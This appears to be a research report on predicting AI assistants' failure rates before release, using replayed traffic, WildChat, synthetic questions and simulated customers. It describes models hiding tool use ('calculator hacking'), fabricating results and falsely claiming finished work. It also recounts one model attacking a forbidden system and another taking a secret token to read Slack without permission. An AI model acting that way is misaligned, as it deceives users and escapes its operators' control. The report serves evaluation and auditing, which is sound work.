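| Fabricating facts: presenting as true what the model's own reasoning indicates is false | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have completed work it has not done | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
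| Calculator hacking: doing a sum in the browser tool while appearing to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 15.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 12.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |

Replay's best forecast was for false claims about tools, which more than tripled, almost exactly as predicted. Its worst forecasts were for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. These three faults largely determined the average. Replay also failed to predict a rise in replies that encourage emotional dependence, which went from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 when the forecast was 10.6.

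Replay's forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Replay's advantage on the large changes is almost inevitable, because a forecast of no change does badly when the change is large. But a company that relies on last month's rates will never get a warning about its next model. Replay can provide one, as it did for the false claims about tools, even if its average score is no better.

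### How the forecasts changed after registration

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production outcomes until the next day.

During the analysis, the researchers found two mistakes of their own, both of which had made replay look better than it was. They had miscalculated the forecasts from difficult prompts, and they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

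| Version of the forecasts | Replay against old rates | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better for 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | Better for 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before the team saw outcomes | Better for 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better for 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Corrected, after the team saw outcomes | Better for 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better for 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

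The copying error explains the whole change in the comparison with old rates between the April 20 version and the corrected one. It put the old rate for fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The actual rate was 322.3, so replay's forecast of 127.2 was better than the miscopied figure but clearly worse than the correct one.

The *p*-values come from a sign-flip test. If replay and the difficult prompts were equally good, the difference between their scores in each category could just as easily have favored the other method. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favor replay at least as strongly as the real results do, which gives *p* = 24/512 = 0.047. With two more such combinations, *p* would have exceeded the usual threshold of 0.05.

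The researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts avoid that problem and predate the release, but their lead over the difficult prompts was small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the lead in the corrected version comes from non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, the two categories in which GPT-5.4 had passed every difficult prompt.

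In its shorter account, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered and leaves out the April revision. The full paper discloses the revision and gives the results for all three versions.

### Calculator hacking, the one new fault

A set of difficult prompts covers failures that somebody has already noticed, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones. Replaying ordinary traffic can reveal a fault that no earlier model had, because the new model writes its own replies.

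Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new kind of misaligned behavior that OpenAI's researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from the period they studied. If a user asks for 18% of 4,250, for example, the model might do the calculation in its browser tool but behave as though it had searched the web for the answer. The answer may well be correct, so a test that checked only answers would probably miss the fault. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

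Researchers who later ran an automated audit on GPT-5.1's replayed replies concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. Old conversations seem to be enough to reveal the behavior. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in production.

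This result is encouraging, but it involves only one fault, and an easy one to find. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study, so the audit's success is little evidence of how well it would detect a fault a hundred times rarer. The audit was also retrospective, so the researchers already knew there was something to find. Before a release, they would have had to decide which of the audit's findings to take seriously.

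Replay did much worse at estimating how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, which was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for that model. This was apparently because the replay did not fully reproduce the production environment.

The release of GPT-5.4 did not provide another test of whether replay finds new faults. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, and their audit of real conversations found none. A fault at that rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with less than a 1% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. But the calculation assumes that the audit catches any fault that occurs at least ten times, and the main evidence for that is the single success with calculator hacking.

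### Ordinary chats and synthetic scenarios can rank models alike

Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic give very different failure rates, but in one comparison they gave almost the same ranking of models by safety.

Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each response contained any misaligned behavior, without giving it a list of faults to look for. They then compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. Petri generates synthetic multi-turn conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct such as deception, self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight.

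Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in each. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.97. This agreement is surprising given how ordinary the WildChat prompts are. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. Ordinary prompts may reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior that also holds in high-stakes situations. If so, an inexpensive test on everyday conversations could reveal a good deal about serious misconduct. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores depend heavily on common failings, such as going along with users too readily, inventing facts or refusing the wrong requests. In that case, both methods measure general quality,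 and their agreement provides little evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

Release dates might also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over successive releases, and any two tests on which newer models score better will produce similar rankings of old and new models. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

The measurements also have problems. Some points in the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models from their release dates. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. When they repeated the WildChat ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs changed places. This suggests that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't rule out that bias, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

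Such agreement is not guaranteed. Brokman and colleagues, for example, got conflicting scanner results for GPT-4o and Command-R. A reliable ranking might help the bank choose between two models, but the bank would still not know how often its assistant will give unauthorized investment advice.

### Forecasts in system cards since June 2026

OpenAI published the study in June 2026 and the GPT-5.6 card in July. The card includes results on both ordinary traffic and difficult prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and the two sets of results point to different problems.

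On the difficult prompts, the share of acceptable replies about graphic violence, which OpenAI now calls gore, fell from 80.0% with GPT-5.5 to 70.8%. The share for sexual content rose only slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%. Replay instead predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI found no other significant changes in disallowed content.

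Neither result is strong evidence on its own. A change counts as significant in the forecasts if its *p*-value is below 0.1, with no correction for testing many categories. With ten or so categories, about one such result would be likely by chance. The drop on gore prompts is larger, but OpenAI chose those prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI decided that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk, because the rate was still low.

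Knowing how the previous forecasts turned out would help. OpenAI published experimental forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its replay system too much to check them fairly. It says it will prioritize such checks for future cards.

The card does report how closely GPT-5.5's replies in replay matched its replies in production. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. This is a useful check on the replay system, but because it involves only a model already in use, it can't show how well replay predicts the behavior of a new one.

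The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. That would be good news if OpenAI has fixed the problem that made the GPT-5.4 forecast miss most of it, and the low median error suggests some improvement. But the median error can be low even when the forecast for one fault is badly wrong, as it was for GPT-5.4.

The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a forecast for the company's own employees using Codex, but not for ChatGPT users. OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and counted cases of severe misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra had 34 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. In a similar replay of 50,319 tasks, the smaller GPT-6 Sol had 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66.

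In a much harsher test from the same card, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and placed another system nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The improvement was smaller on ordinary tasks, where severe misbehavior fell by only about half and Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. In one case, an employee asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. It took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nobody in the conversation had given it permission.

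## Test one application with real or generated questions

OpenAI could compare difficult prompts with ordinary traffic because it had both. A bank has no traffic before it launches its assistant, and after launch it may not want testers to read customers' messages. The usual substitute is to have a language model write questions, either from a short description of the assistant, as Giskard's scan does, or from the bank's documents. Writing realistic questions ought to be easier for a bank's assistant than for ChatGPT, because people ask a bank about a limited range of things.

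### Real and synthetic queries at an encyclopedia

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares real and synthetic queries for the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering service. The service searches about 240,000 articles, and a language model writes an answer from the results. If the search finds nothing, the service declines to answer.

The researchers wanted to know how often the search itself needs a language model. Hybrid, the best search without one, combines keyword matching with a comparison of meanings. HyDE, the most expensive alternative, has a language model write an imaginary answer to the query and then looks for articles that resemble it. The researchers ran these and three other kinds of search on four sets of 1,000 queries.

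One set of questions came from the service's logs. GPT-5.2 read articles and wrote a second set of questions that the articles answer. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rewrote the second set once as keyword phrases and once as natural-sounding questions.

| Set of queries | Average length | Share with a question mark | Example, in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7.0 words | 30% | Human anatomy |
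| Written by GPT-5.2 | 21.5 words | 86% | A yes-or-no question about impressionism, with an instruction to justify the answer briefly |
| Rewritten as keywords | 6.5 words | 11% | impressionism French painting 19th-century style |
| Rewritten as natural questions | 14.4 words | 99% | What distinguishes impressionism from earlier European painting traditions? |

Hussain and Nielbo report that only 27.8% of real queries needed a language model, compared with the over 90% implied by the synthetic ones, but the two figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which Hybrid found no articles. The 90% seems to reflect HyDE's 93–95% success rate on the synthetic queries. Under the rule used for the real queries, between about 21% and 38% of the synthetic ones needed a language model, depending on the set.

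A fairer comparison is Hybrid with and without HyDE. Adding HyDE raised the share of real queries with at least one article from 72.2% to 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 points. The gain was 32.9 points on the synthetic keyword phrases, so using them instead of real queries more than doubled the language model's apparent benefit.

An error of this size can lead a team to choose the wrong design. The researchers also tried a system that runs Hybrid first and calls a language model only if Hybrid finds nothing. On real queries, this gave better answers than always using HyDE and cut the average time from 96 seconds to 66. On two of the three synthetic sets, always using HyDE scored higher. A team with only those two sets would probably have chosen to always use HyDE, which was slower and gave real users worse answers.

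### Why the synthetic queries misled

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the gap to how people write. Real users often type a short phrase that names a topic, so keyword matching easily finds the relevant article. Generated queries are usually full sentences with a broader vocabulary, so they share fewer words with the article.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because the synthetic keyword phrases were slightly shorter than the real queries and still exaggerated the benefit of HyDE. Word choice seems to matter more. A person curious about impressionism might type only that word, while the rewriting model added the country, the art form and the century.

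GPT-5.2, the generator, was shown real queries as examples of style, but its own queries were still three times as long on average. Its prompt also required every query to make sense on its own and specified structures such as lists and comparisons. These instructions probably outweighed the examples. A bank that gives a generator a few customer messages should check whether the output resembles them.

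The synthetic queries also made retrieval failures look rarer than they were. HyDE found nothing for 13.6% of real queries but for only 5–7% of synthetic ones. This is probably because each synthetic query started from an article, so the encyclopedia always contained an answer. Real users also ask about things it doesn't cover. If the bank generated questions from its policy documents, it would rarely test what the assistant does when no document has the answer. In that situation, the assistant might invent a mortgage rate.

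The study measured whether a search found articles, not whether the answers were safe. It also covered only one Danish reference work, whose users may type more as they would to a search engine than to a bank. It is good evidence that generated questions can mislead a team about its own system, but it does not show how much they would distort a rate of harmful replies.

### Searching for realistic questions that fail

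Looking for questions that customers might plausibly ask and that the application is especially likely to answer badly could be a more efficient way to find faults. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and tested it on a shopping assistant that answers questions about 100 vacuums, diapers, sofas and televisions.

PQR has two loops. The first rewrites questions by adding typos, substituting synonyms, or rephrasing them to suit a type of shopper, a situation or a tone of voice. A grader then scores the assistant's answers. The loop keeps the questions that drew the worst answers and the kinds of rewriting that worked best, then starts again.

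The second loop rewrites the prompt that produces the questions. A language model reviews the questions, answers and scores so far. It explains what made the assistant fail or succeed and why some questions sound artificial, and notes which kinds of failure are still rare. It then writes three new prompts: one that builds on what worked, one that tries a different approach and one that aims at the rarest failures. The system keeps the prompts whose questions cause the most failures.

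In one example, the system first asked how many audio inputs a television had. The second loop led to a question that also covered a 3.5 mm cable, and the first loop added misspellings. The assistant answered only that the television had two audio inputs. A real shopper could easily have asked the same question.

Lu and colleagues compared PQR with four earlier methods: GEPA and ACE, which improve the prompt, and TAP and PAIR, which rewrite the questions. The table shows the results with GPT-5 mini as the generator. Experts from e-commerce companies rated the realism of the questions meant to draw unhelpful answers, and language models rated the realism of those meant to draw unsafe ones.

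| Source of questions | Unhelpful answers | Realism (1–3, experts) | Unsafe answers | Realism (1–5, models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQR | 56.3% | 2.50 | 18.2% | 4.36 |
| GEPA | 45.6% | 2.24 | 7.1% | 1.87 |
| ACE | 39.6% | 1.66 | 2.3% | 2.73 |
| TAP | 33.4% | 1.55 | 8.1% | 2.28 |
| PAIR | 31.6% | 1.51 | 22.8% | 1.74 |
| Real shoppers | not given | 2.69 | not given | 4.61 |

PQR was the best at finding unhelpful answers, and the experts rated its questions almost as realistic as real ones. But language models judging the same task gave PQR's questions 3.66 out of 5, slightly below GEPA's 3.81 and well below the 4.51 for real questions.

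PQR did less well at finding unsafe answers. PAIR found more, though its questions hardly resembled a shopper's. With Gemma 3 as the generator instead, PQR again came second, at 9.3% to ACE's 10.9%. Lu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary vague question is often enough to get an unhelpful answer, while unsafe answers more often require a hostile or unnatural question. A system that must keep its questions realistic is therefore at a disadvantage.

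The 56% figure is not an estimate of how often shoppers get unhelpful answers. The researchers collected real shoppers' questions but used them only as a standard for realism and variety. Without a failure rate for those questions, readers can't tell whether 56% is twice or fifty times the rate in actual use.

The changes in PQR's prompts suggest that it is much too high. After one round, a prompt already told the generator to include an ambiguity or a detail probably missing from the product information. The grading instructions give the lowest score to an answer that only says a detail is missing and offers no alternative, so PQR had partly learned to ask for things the shop had never written down. Real shoppers do this too, and the shop should know about it, but PQR's results don't show how often they do it.

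### Building questions from a taxonomy

Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, instead worked out in advance which subjects and people a test should cover. They tested four general-purpose models rather than a single application, but on two narrow subjects, medical advice and self-harm.

NodeSyn divides a subject into topics, subtopics and specific terms. A language model proposes the first two levels, and experts check them. A second model, trained on 2,576 examples from experts, supplies the specific terms. NodeSyn then searches the web for published work on each branch and records which occupations, groups and countries are most affected. Finally, it puts all this into a template and prompts a language model to write questions from those people's point of view. In an example about cultural representation, the terms "heritage," "culinary" and "recipes," combined with Poland,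 led to a request for a video of a family making a poppy seed roll.

For comparison, the researchers had a language model write generic questions without the taxonomy, and they also took questions that people had written for existing tests. Averaged over the four models, the failure rates were:

| Subject | Generic synthetic questions | Questions written by people | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 6.5% | 23.6% | 29.8% |
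| Self-harm | 5.1% | 7.9% | 16.5% |

The low rate for generic medical questions is partly due to the prompt used to generate them. The researchers asked for questions with an explicit demand for a diagnosis or treatment, an urgent reason, and an attempt to get around the model's safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction. A model can easily recognize such a question as a request for medical advice and add a disclaimer. The other two sets contained more indirect questions, which Rashid and colleagues think may explain some of the difference.

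The same thing could happen at the bank. "Ignore your rules and tell me which fund to buy" is an obvious test of the ban on investment advice, and the assistant will probably refuse. The customer who has 40,000 dollars in a checking account and asks whether to move it may be more likely to get advice. A test that used only questions of the first kind would then understate how often the assistant gives investment advice, even though those questions look more dangerous.

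The 30% failure rate for NodeSyn is not the share of answers that could hurt somebody, because a medical answer counted as a failure only if it had no disclaimer. A model that said it was not a doctor and then recommended specific doses of a drug passed, while a model that gave sensible general information without a disclaimer failed. Questions about malpractice liability were among the largest sources of failures, and it isn't obvious that answers to them need a warning that the model is not a doctor.

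None of the three sets came from recorded use of the models. NodeSyn's template includes the topic, the people and the country, but not how often anyone asks such a question, so a rare concern could receive as many test questions as a common one. This helps ensure that a test doesn't overlook a group of people, but the average over all the questions isn't a rate users would experience.

### When generated questions overstate or understate a problem

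Generated questions tend to overstate how often a system fails if the generator selects for questions that cause failures. Suppose the bank generates 10,000 believable questions about savings, and the assistant gives unauthorized advice in reply to 100 of them, or 1%. A search program keeps those 100 and 78 that the assistant handled correctly. The assistant fails on 100 of the 178 questions kept, or 56%. An expert who rated these questions one at a time would find them all realistic, because a customer might have written any of them.

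Generated questions tend to understate a problem if they make the test easier than real use. The generator may write questions that are obviously dangerous, or that the available documents always answer. It may also leave out the confusion and missing details that cause trouble in practice. One set of questions can have both kinds of error, as the encyclopedia's did.

Weighting the results can correct for a generated set that has the wrong proportions of each kind of message, but it won't help if the generated savings questions are easier or harder than the ones customers ask.

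A higher failure count is a reasonable goal for a fault-finding tool, provided the faults differ, but it is not evidence that the questions are representative. The bank could get a failure rate close to 100% by finding one question that the assistant reliably fails and sending it a thousand times.

### Simulated customers

Testing an assistant that holds a conversation takes more than a single generated question, because something has to reply when the assistant asks for an order number or proposes a refund. Many tests now use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. Recent studies compare simulators with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The customer might want to return an item or book a flight, and the assistant has to follow company policy and make the right changes in a database.

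Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out the 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to provide all the necessary information at the start, show little real uncertainty, and respond to the assistant's mistakes by changing course without objecting. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On an index of similarity to human behavior, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

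This kind of error could hide the faults a bank most needs to find. A real customer may give the wrong date for a disputed charge, forget to mention a second card, or insist that the assistant is wrong. If the simulated customer never does any of this, the test won't show how the assistant handles it.

Simulators can make an assistant look worse as well as better. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty by how often an assistant succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts, from never to always. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try the same tasks with the same assistant. To measure the disagreement, they used

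$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level *i* and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level.

For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator. These errors partly cancel out, so the averages alone make the simulator look fairly accurate. Across the six levels, the average success rate was 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulator, the latter because of how the researchers chose the tasks.

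Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An assistant that fails five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth, even with the same simulator, and there were only three tasks at each level. But the results also depended on who the customer was. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Replacing one simulator with another changed the success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

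For vulnerability testing, it matters even more whether the assistant fails in the same ways. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, examined this using 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues. Their method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into instructions about how the user behaves, such as how much they reveal at once. A language model then follows these instructions while attempting the same task.

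The researchers checked whether the type of failure was the same when the assistant was to blame for a failure with both the person and the simulated copy. They scored agreement with macro-F1, which gives rare and common types of failure equal weight and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The best simulator scored 0.24. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, since two people attempting the same task can also run into different problems. Still, a score this low means that failures found with simulated customers are a poor guide to which failures particular customers will encounter.

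The bank shouldn't choose a simulator just because its messages are believable. When GPT-5.4 mini played the customer, a method called PPol produced the conversations that a judge found hardest to tell from human ones. But its success rate differed from the human rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 9 for the same model with no instructions about personality.

Most people in these studies were paid to act out tasks the researchers gave them, and were not dealing with lost money or missed flights of their own. Real customers may be more impatient and less clear about what they want, so the gap between simulators and actual use could be larger than these results suggest.

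### Testing the effect of a usage sample

None of these studies ran one scanner on the same application with and without a usage sample. Hussain and Nielbo gave their generator real queries as examples but had no version without them, so their results don't show whether the examples helped. PQR and NodeSyn differ from the methods they were compared with in several ways. It is therefore still unclear how much a usage sample improves a scanner's findings.

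The bank could run the comparison itself. It would generate 500 messages from a description of the assistant, and another 500 from the same description plus 50 real messages. A third set would be 500 other real messages, sent unchanged. The bank would use the same model, number of attempts and grader for all three sets. If 50 examples were too few, it could train a generator on many more conversations, using differential privacy to limit how much any one customer affects the generator's output.

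Failure counts alone might not be enough, because if failures are as rare as in the earlier example, 500 real messages will probably produce none. The bank would learn more at first by comparing the length and topics of the messages, how many contain pasted text, and how many ask for something that none of its documents covers.

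## Find a source of realistic traffic

That comparison requires 550 real messages, and a bank that hasn't launched its assistant has none. An auditor can look for realistic traffic in five sources: the application's own logs, the model provider's logs, public chat datasets, conversations that users donate, and people who agree to try the system.

### The application's own logs

An application's own logs are usually the closest match to its future traffic, because they record the same customers using the same product. With a bank's assistant, for example, the bank decides who may read the logs, so an outside auditor needs its cooperation. The logs contain nothing from customers who prefer to phone or visit a branch, and little from anyone who tried the assistant once and gave up.

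A log can also contain many test conversations. *EduWild* (2026) examines chatbots that teachers in higher education built during an online course. Nearly half of the 1,726 conversations came from people trying the chatbots out: 741 from the teachers who had built them and 85 from other teachers on the course. The researchers looked for failures only in the other 900. The bank should likewise remove its own staff's chats, especially those from the first few weeks. It should also keep an identifier that links messages from the same customer. *EduWild*'s end users came through anonymous links, and a log like that doesn't show whether 40 similar questions came from 40 people or one.

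How quickly logs become outdated is less clear. For the forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers sampled GPT-5.2's traffic over about seven weeks, since a long window should even out seasonal changes. They later found that the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this, but the researchers now suspect that the most recent traffic would have been better.

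The age of the conversations still caused less error than the replay itself. The GPT-5.2 conversations were between six weeks and three and a half months old when the researchers measured GPT-5.4's actual rates. If the replay had reproduced the production environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with 21-fold for calculator hacking.

### A model provider's logs

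OpenAI and Anthropic have far more conversations than any bank, but few outsiders can use them, and even their own researchers often work with a filtered selection. The table lists what OpenAI's study left out. The right-hand column is partly guesswork, because the study does not compare the ChatGPT conversations it excluded with those it kept.

| Left out of OpenAI's sample | What the sample may lack as a result |
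|---|---|
| Users who opted out of model improvement | People who worry about privacy, and perhaps their more sensitive questions |
| Temporary Chats | Subjects that people don't want in their chat history, such as debts |
| Conversations with attached files | Uploaded statements and contracts, and any instructions hidden in them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work inside large organizations |
| API traffic | Assistants that other companies have built, such as the bank's |
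| Codex traffic | Long tasks in which the model edits files and runs commands |

The missing attachments are a serious gap for the bank. In the invented traffic used earlier, messages with pasted documents caused 40% of all failures. OpenAI's sample would include a card statement pasted into the chat but not an uploaded one. OpenAI attributes this exclusion to technical limits and says its rates best represent the filtered traffic.

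OpenAI also publishes statistics on what people use ChatGPT for. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only from accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI says the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. An auditor could use the data to check the mix of topics in a sample, but they contain no conversations to replay.

Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR, design their own studies of Claude's traffic. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and percentages.

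This selection had gaps much like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. For its coding agent, Claude Code, it included only consumers who had agreed to let their data be used to improve its models. Anthropic also chose groups it already had a relationship with. An ordinary auditor can't count on such access. Even these three groups could not have replayed a conversation themselves, though a provider could run a test on an auditor's behalf.

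One provider's traffic may also be a poor guide to another's. *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses, while Anthropic's Claude has the edge* (Nolan, 2025) describes studies in which ChatGPT led in personal use and Claude in business. A bank that switches models should not assume the new provider's published rates come from similar users.

### How researchers collected WildChat

Anyone can download a public chat dataset, which makes it the obvious substitute for a provider's logs. OpenAI's researchers tested WildChat for this purpose. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WildChat*) put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI applications. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree to the collection and publication of their chats and then confirm it. The dataset contains about a million conversations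 from 204,736 IP addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. About three quarters used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model.

WildChat leaves out anybody who was unwilling to have a conversation published, probably including most people with a question about their own bank account. It also seems to have attracted experienced users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat conversations from before September 2024 with Microsoft's Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. The table shows some of the subjects that occasional users (active on ten days or fewer) talked about.

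| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Business and finance | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

WildChat's users as a whole resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. Hicke and Tomlinson think the likely reason is that WildChat's chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, since people who open it from a search engine may have more facts to look up. But a bank's customers are probably more like Copilot's occasional users than like people who went to Hugging Face for a free chatbot.

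WildChat also contains an unusual amount of sexual material. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages, compared with 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people chose to share. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the flagged messages. A few people can greatly affect such figures. Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak prompt 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

### WildChat as a substitute for production traffic

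Outside researchers can't normally check a forecast based on WildChat, because they don't know how often a model fails in production. OpenAI's researchers, who have that information, replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting failure rates with those in production.

Two accounts of this work give different figures. The paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, covers those three models. The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and covers 19 faults.

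Both measure how far a forecast rate is from the actual rate as a ratio:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{actual}}},\ \frac{r_{\text{actual}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

An error of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the actual rate. In the paper, the mean error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001). If a fault occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 8 or 49, and 1.75 means about 11 or 35.

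The paper also tests whether WildChat can show which of two models will perform better on a given fault. It was right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing (*p* = 0.0025). But a bank that used it to choose between two models based on one fault would choose wrongly more than a third of the time.

In Sheahan and Carroll's results for five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The forecasts can still help distinguish common faults from rare ones, because the rates they studied spanned four orders of magnitude. When they ranked the models on each fault, the WildChat and production rankings had a mean correlation of 0.57.

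#### Faults tied to agents

WildChat did much worse on faults that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six faults in this group: false claims of finished work, false claims of background work, fabricated facts, false claims about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. They report raw errors about 37 times as large for these faults as for the others.

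The same post also reports a mean error of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment faults. Six of those eight are the agent-related ones, so the 37 and the 3.6 cannot be the same kind of average. A few cases may account for most of the 37, because a ratio becomes very large when one of the rates is close to zero. However, errors were also significantly larger for the six agent-related faults on a second measure that allows for chance in small counts, so the weakness is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

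This is also to be expected, because the conversations are short and rarely involve tools. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was an exception. But ChatGPT's traffic contains much less agent work than Codex's, so WildChat could be an even poorer guide to an assistant that files disputes and moves money.

#### Graders that cannot see the reasoning

OpenAI's grader could read the model's full reasoning when it looked for misalignment, but outside auditors usually can't. In the paper, which covers three models, hiding the reasoning raised the mean error for these faults from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.115). In the blog post, which covers five models, the error rose from 3.6 to 4.0.

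In the blog post, the loss was much larger than average for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense because the reasoning may be the only place where a model's uncertainty shows. An auditor without access to the reasoning could still test for investment advice or leaked balances, since both are visible in the reply.

#### Whether outsiders would do as well

An outside auditor should probably expect larger errors than OpenAI reports. The researchers replayed WildChat through the full set of safety systems used with the model in production, while an outsider would normally have only the API. They also warn that WildChat may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models especially well, because it came from users of earlier OpenAI models.

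Anthropic's experience supports that warning. Because the three outside groups couldn't read Claude's conversations, they first tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's casual and creative conversations. The groups were classifying conversations, not forecasting failures, but an auditor who uses WildChat to write a grader's instructions could run into the same problem.

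### Newer public datasets

Several public datasets are more recent than WildChat or come from more than one chatbot.

| Dataset | Where the conversations come from | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free chatbots on Hugging Face | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1.0 million conversations |
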